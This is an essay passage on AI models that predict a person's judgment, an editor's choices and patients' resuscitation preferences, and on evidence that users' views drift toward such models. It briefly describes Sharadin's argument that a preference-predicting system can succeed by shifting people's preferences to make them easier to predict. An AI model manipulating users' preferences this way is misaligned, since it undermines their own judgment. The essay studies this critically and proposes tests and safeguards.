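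The publisher could retrain the model on her new decisions, but he would need to be careful about which submissions she sees. If the model passes her only the 50 submissions it rates highest out of every 500, hardly any short, practical pieces will reach her. Her new decisions will then mostly be about the kind of essay she used to like, and a model trained on them will learn little about how she has changed. He could avoid this by adding some randomly chosen submissions to her pile, without telling her which ones the model had rejected.

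She may also change in response to the model. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes such a process in "Value Capture" (2024). A person has rich and subtle values, or is still developing them. She then enters a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of those values, and she comes to reason mainly from these. Someone who buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy may end up caring mainly about the number of steps. Nguyen objects that she no longer adjusts her values to fit her own life, because somebody else has set them.

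A model of the editor's own judgment probably avoids some of this, since a score based on her past decisions should suit her better than a measure designed for everybody, such as a count of clicks. But the score is still a simplified version of her standard, and it is easier to use. When the nurse's memoir arrives with a score of 41, she has to explain to the publisher why she wants it. After a few such conversations, she might stop arguing for anything below 60.

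The model's measured accuracy would then go up. If she used to agree with it 80% of the time and now agrees 90% of the time, the publisher can't tell from those figures whether the model has learned to judge more like her or she has learned to judge more like the model.

Sharadin thinks machine learning makes this danger worse. A system trained only to predict people's preferences accurately can succeed by reporting those preferences or by changing them so that they are easier to predict, and its training doesn't favour either method. He cites studies in which people came to prefer more extreme videos after being recommended milder ones. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning from how people respond to their recommendations. A model trained once on the editor's old archive isn't rewarded for changing her preferences, because its output can't alter the decisions it was trained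 on, though it could still influence her by accident.

### Whether people move towards the model

The study by Sim and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. They asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. Each person listed what mattered to them, such as independence or time with loved ones, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. The participants then read five scenarios, ranging from having a treatable illness to being in the last weeks of life while relatives disagreed.

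For each scenario, participants recorded their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. They then said whether they agreed with the recommendation, and could give the agent feedback or change their preferences. The agent, built on GPT-4o, used their answers from each round to make its next recommendation.

The individual choices that Sim and colleagues list show that the agent's recommendation matched the person's own choice in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. In the other 19, the agent recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and in nearly half of those (nine) the person then agreed with the agent. Participants therefore said that they agreed with it in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%.

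The agent's 56 matches aren't impressive either, since always giving the group's most common choice for each scenario would have matched 53. This comparison slightly favors the group baseline, because nobody knew the most common choices in advance, but it suggests that much of the agreement had little to do with the individual. NUS Medicine's project website, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, cites the 86.7% as agreement between participants and an early prototype, but Choo warns against treating the figure as a measure of success, since people may have been going along with the agent.

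We don't know how many of the nine really changed their minds. Some may have agreed out of politeness, and others might have reconsidered anyway with another minute to think. One participant said that the agent gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling". Choo points out in Asia Research News that a person who adopts a model's words may also adopt its position, and then have trouble telling which values were originally hers.

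Larger experiments have measured the effect of AI suggestions by comparing people who saw different ones. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts favoured that side more, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had also moved towards it. The survey came soon after the writing, so the shift may not have lasted.

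An AI's influence on a person's judgment can continue after the person stops using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute gave people a simulated medical task in which an AI repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. People who had worked with the AI kept making that mistake when they later did the task without it.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied the situation closest to the editor's in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. People leaned very slightly towards "sad", and an AI trained on their answers leaned that way much more. When other people did the task and saw the AI's answers, their judgments became more biased.

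The faces and the medical images had right answers, unlike essays, so these experiments could measure error. The editor's case may be worse in one respect, because if her model exaggerates her slight preference for first-person accounts, there is no right answer to check it against. But she is an expert with settled opinions and a reputation for unusual choices, so she may resist suggestions better than most people in an experiment.

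### When the model helps her see her own standard

A model could also improve the editor's judgment. Glickman and Sharot found in another task that people became more accurate after working with an accurate AI. In the earlier example, the editor gave 85 to an essay that her formula scored at 60. If she learned that most of the large gaps between her scores and the formula's were on essays by old friends, she might decide that she had been too lenient. She would use the model only to find scores to reconsider, and would correct them by her own standard.

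The P4's developers have a similar use in mind, and NUS Medicine describes a system that shows people which values affect each recommendation and where those values conflict. Earp and colleagues think a P4 could also help surrogates in this way, since a patient's sister who disagreed with its prediction would have to ask whether she was speaking for the patient or for herself.

Some participants in the resuscitation study wanted help of this kind. One said she would ask for resuscitation if she assumed she would return to normal, but would refuse if it meant having a tube in intensive care until she died. She wanted the agent to describe the likely suffering and the chances of recovery. If she changed her choice after learning those facts, she would be applying her existing values to better information. This is less clearly true of someone who changes her choice because the agent's reasons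 sound good.

To test whether the agent helps people discover what they already thought or simply persuades them, researchers could vary what it recommends. Half of the participants would read a well-written case for resuscitation and the other half an equally well-written case against it, with the same medical facts in both. If most people came to agree with whichever case they read, the agent would be persuading them. If both groups moved towards the same choice and still stood by it a month later, that would be much better evidence that the agent had helped them discover their own view.

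As a simpler precaution, the editor can write down her verdict on each submission before she sees the model's score, as the participants did, and read some submissions that never receive a score. If she changes a verdict, she can record why. After a year, the publisher could check whether her first verdicts had moved closer to the model's, and ask her to reread the submissions on which she had changed her mind.
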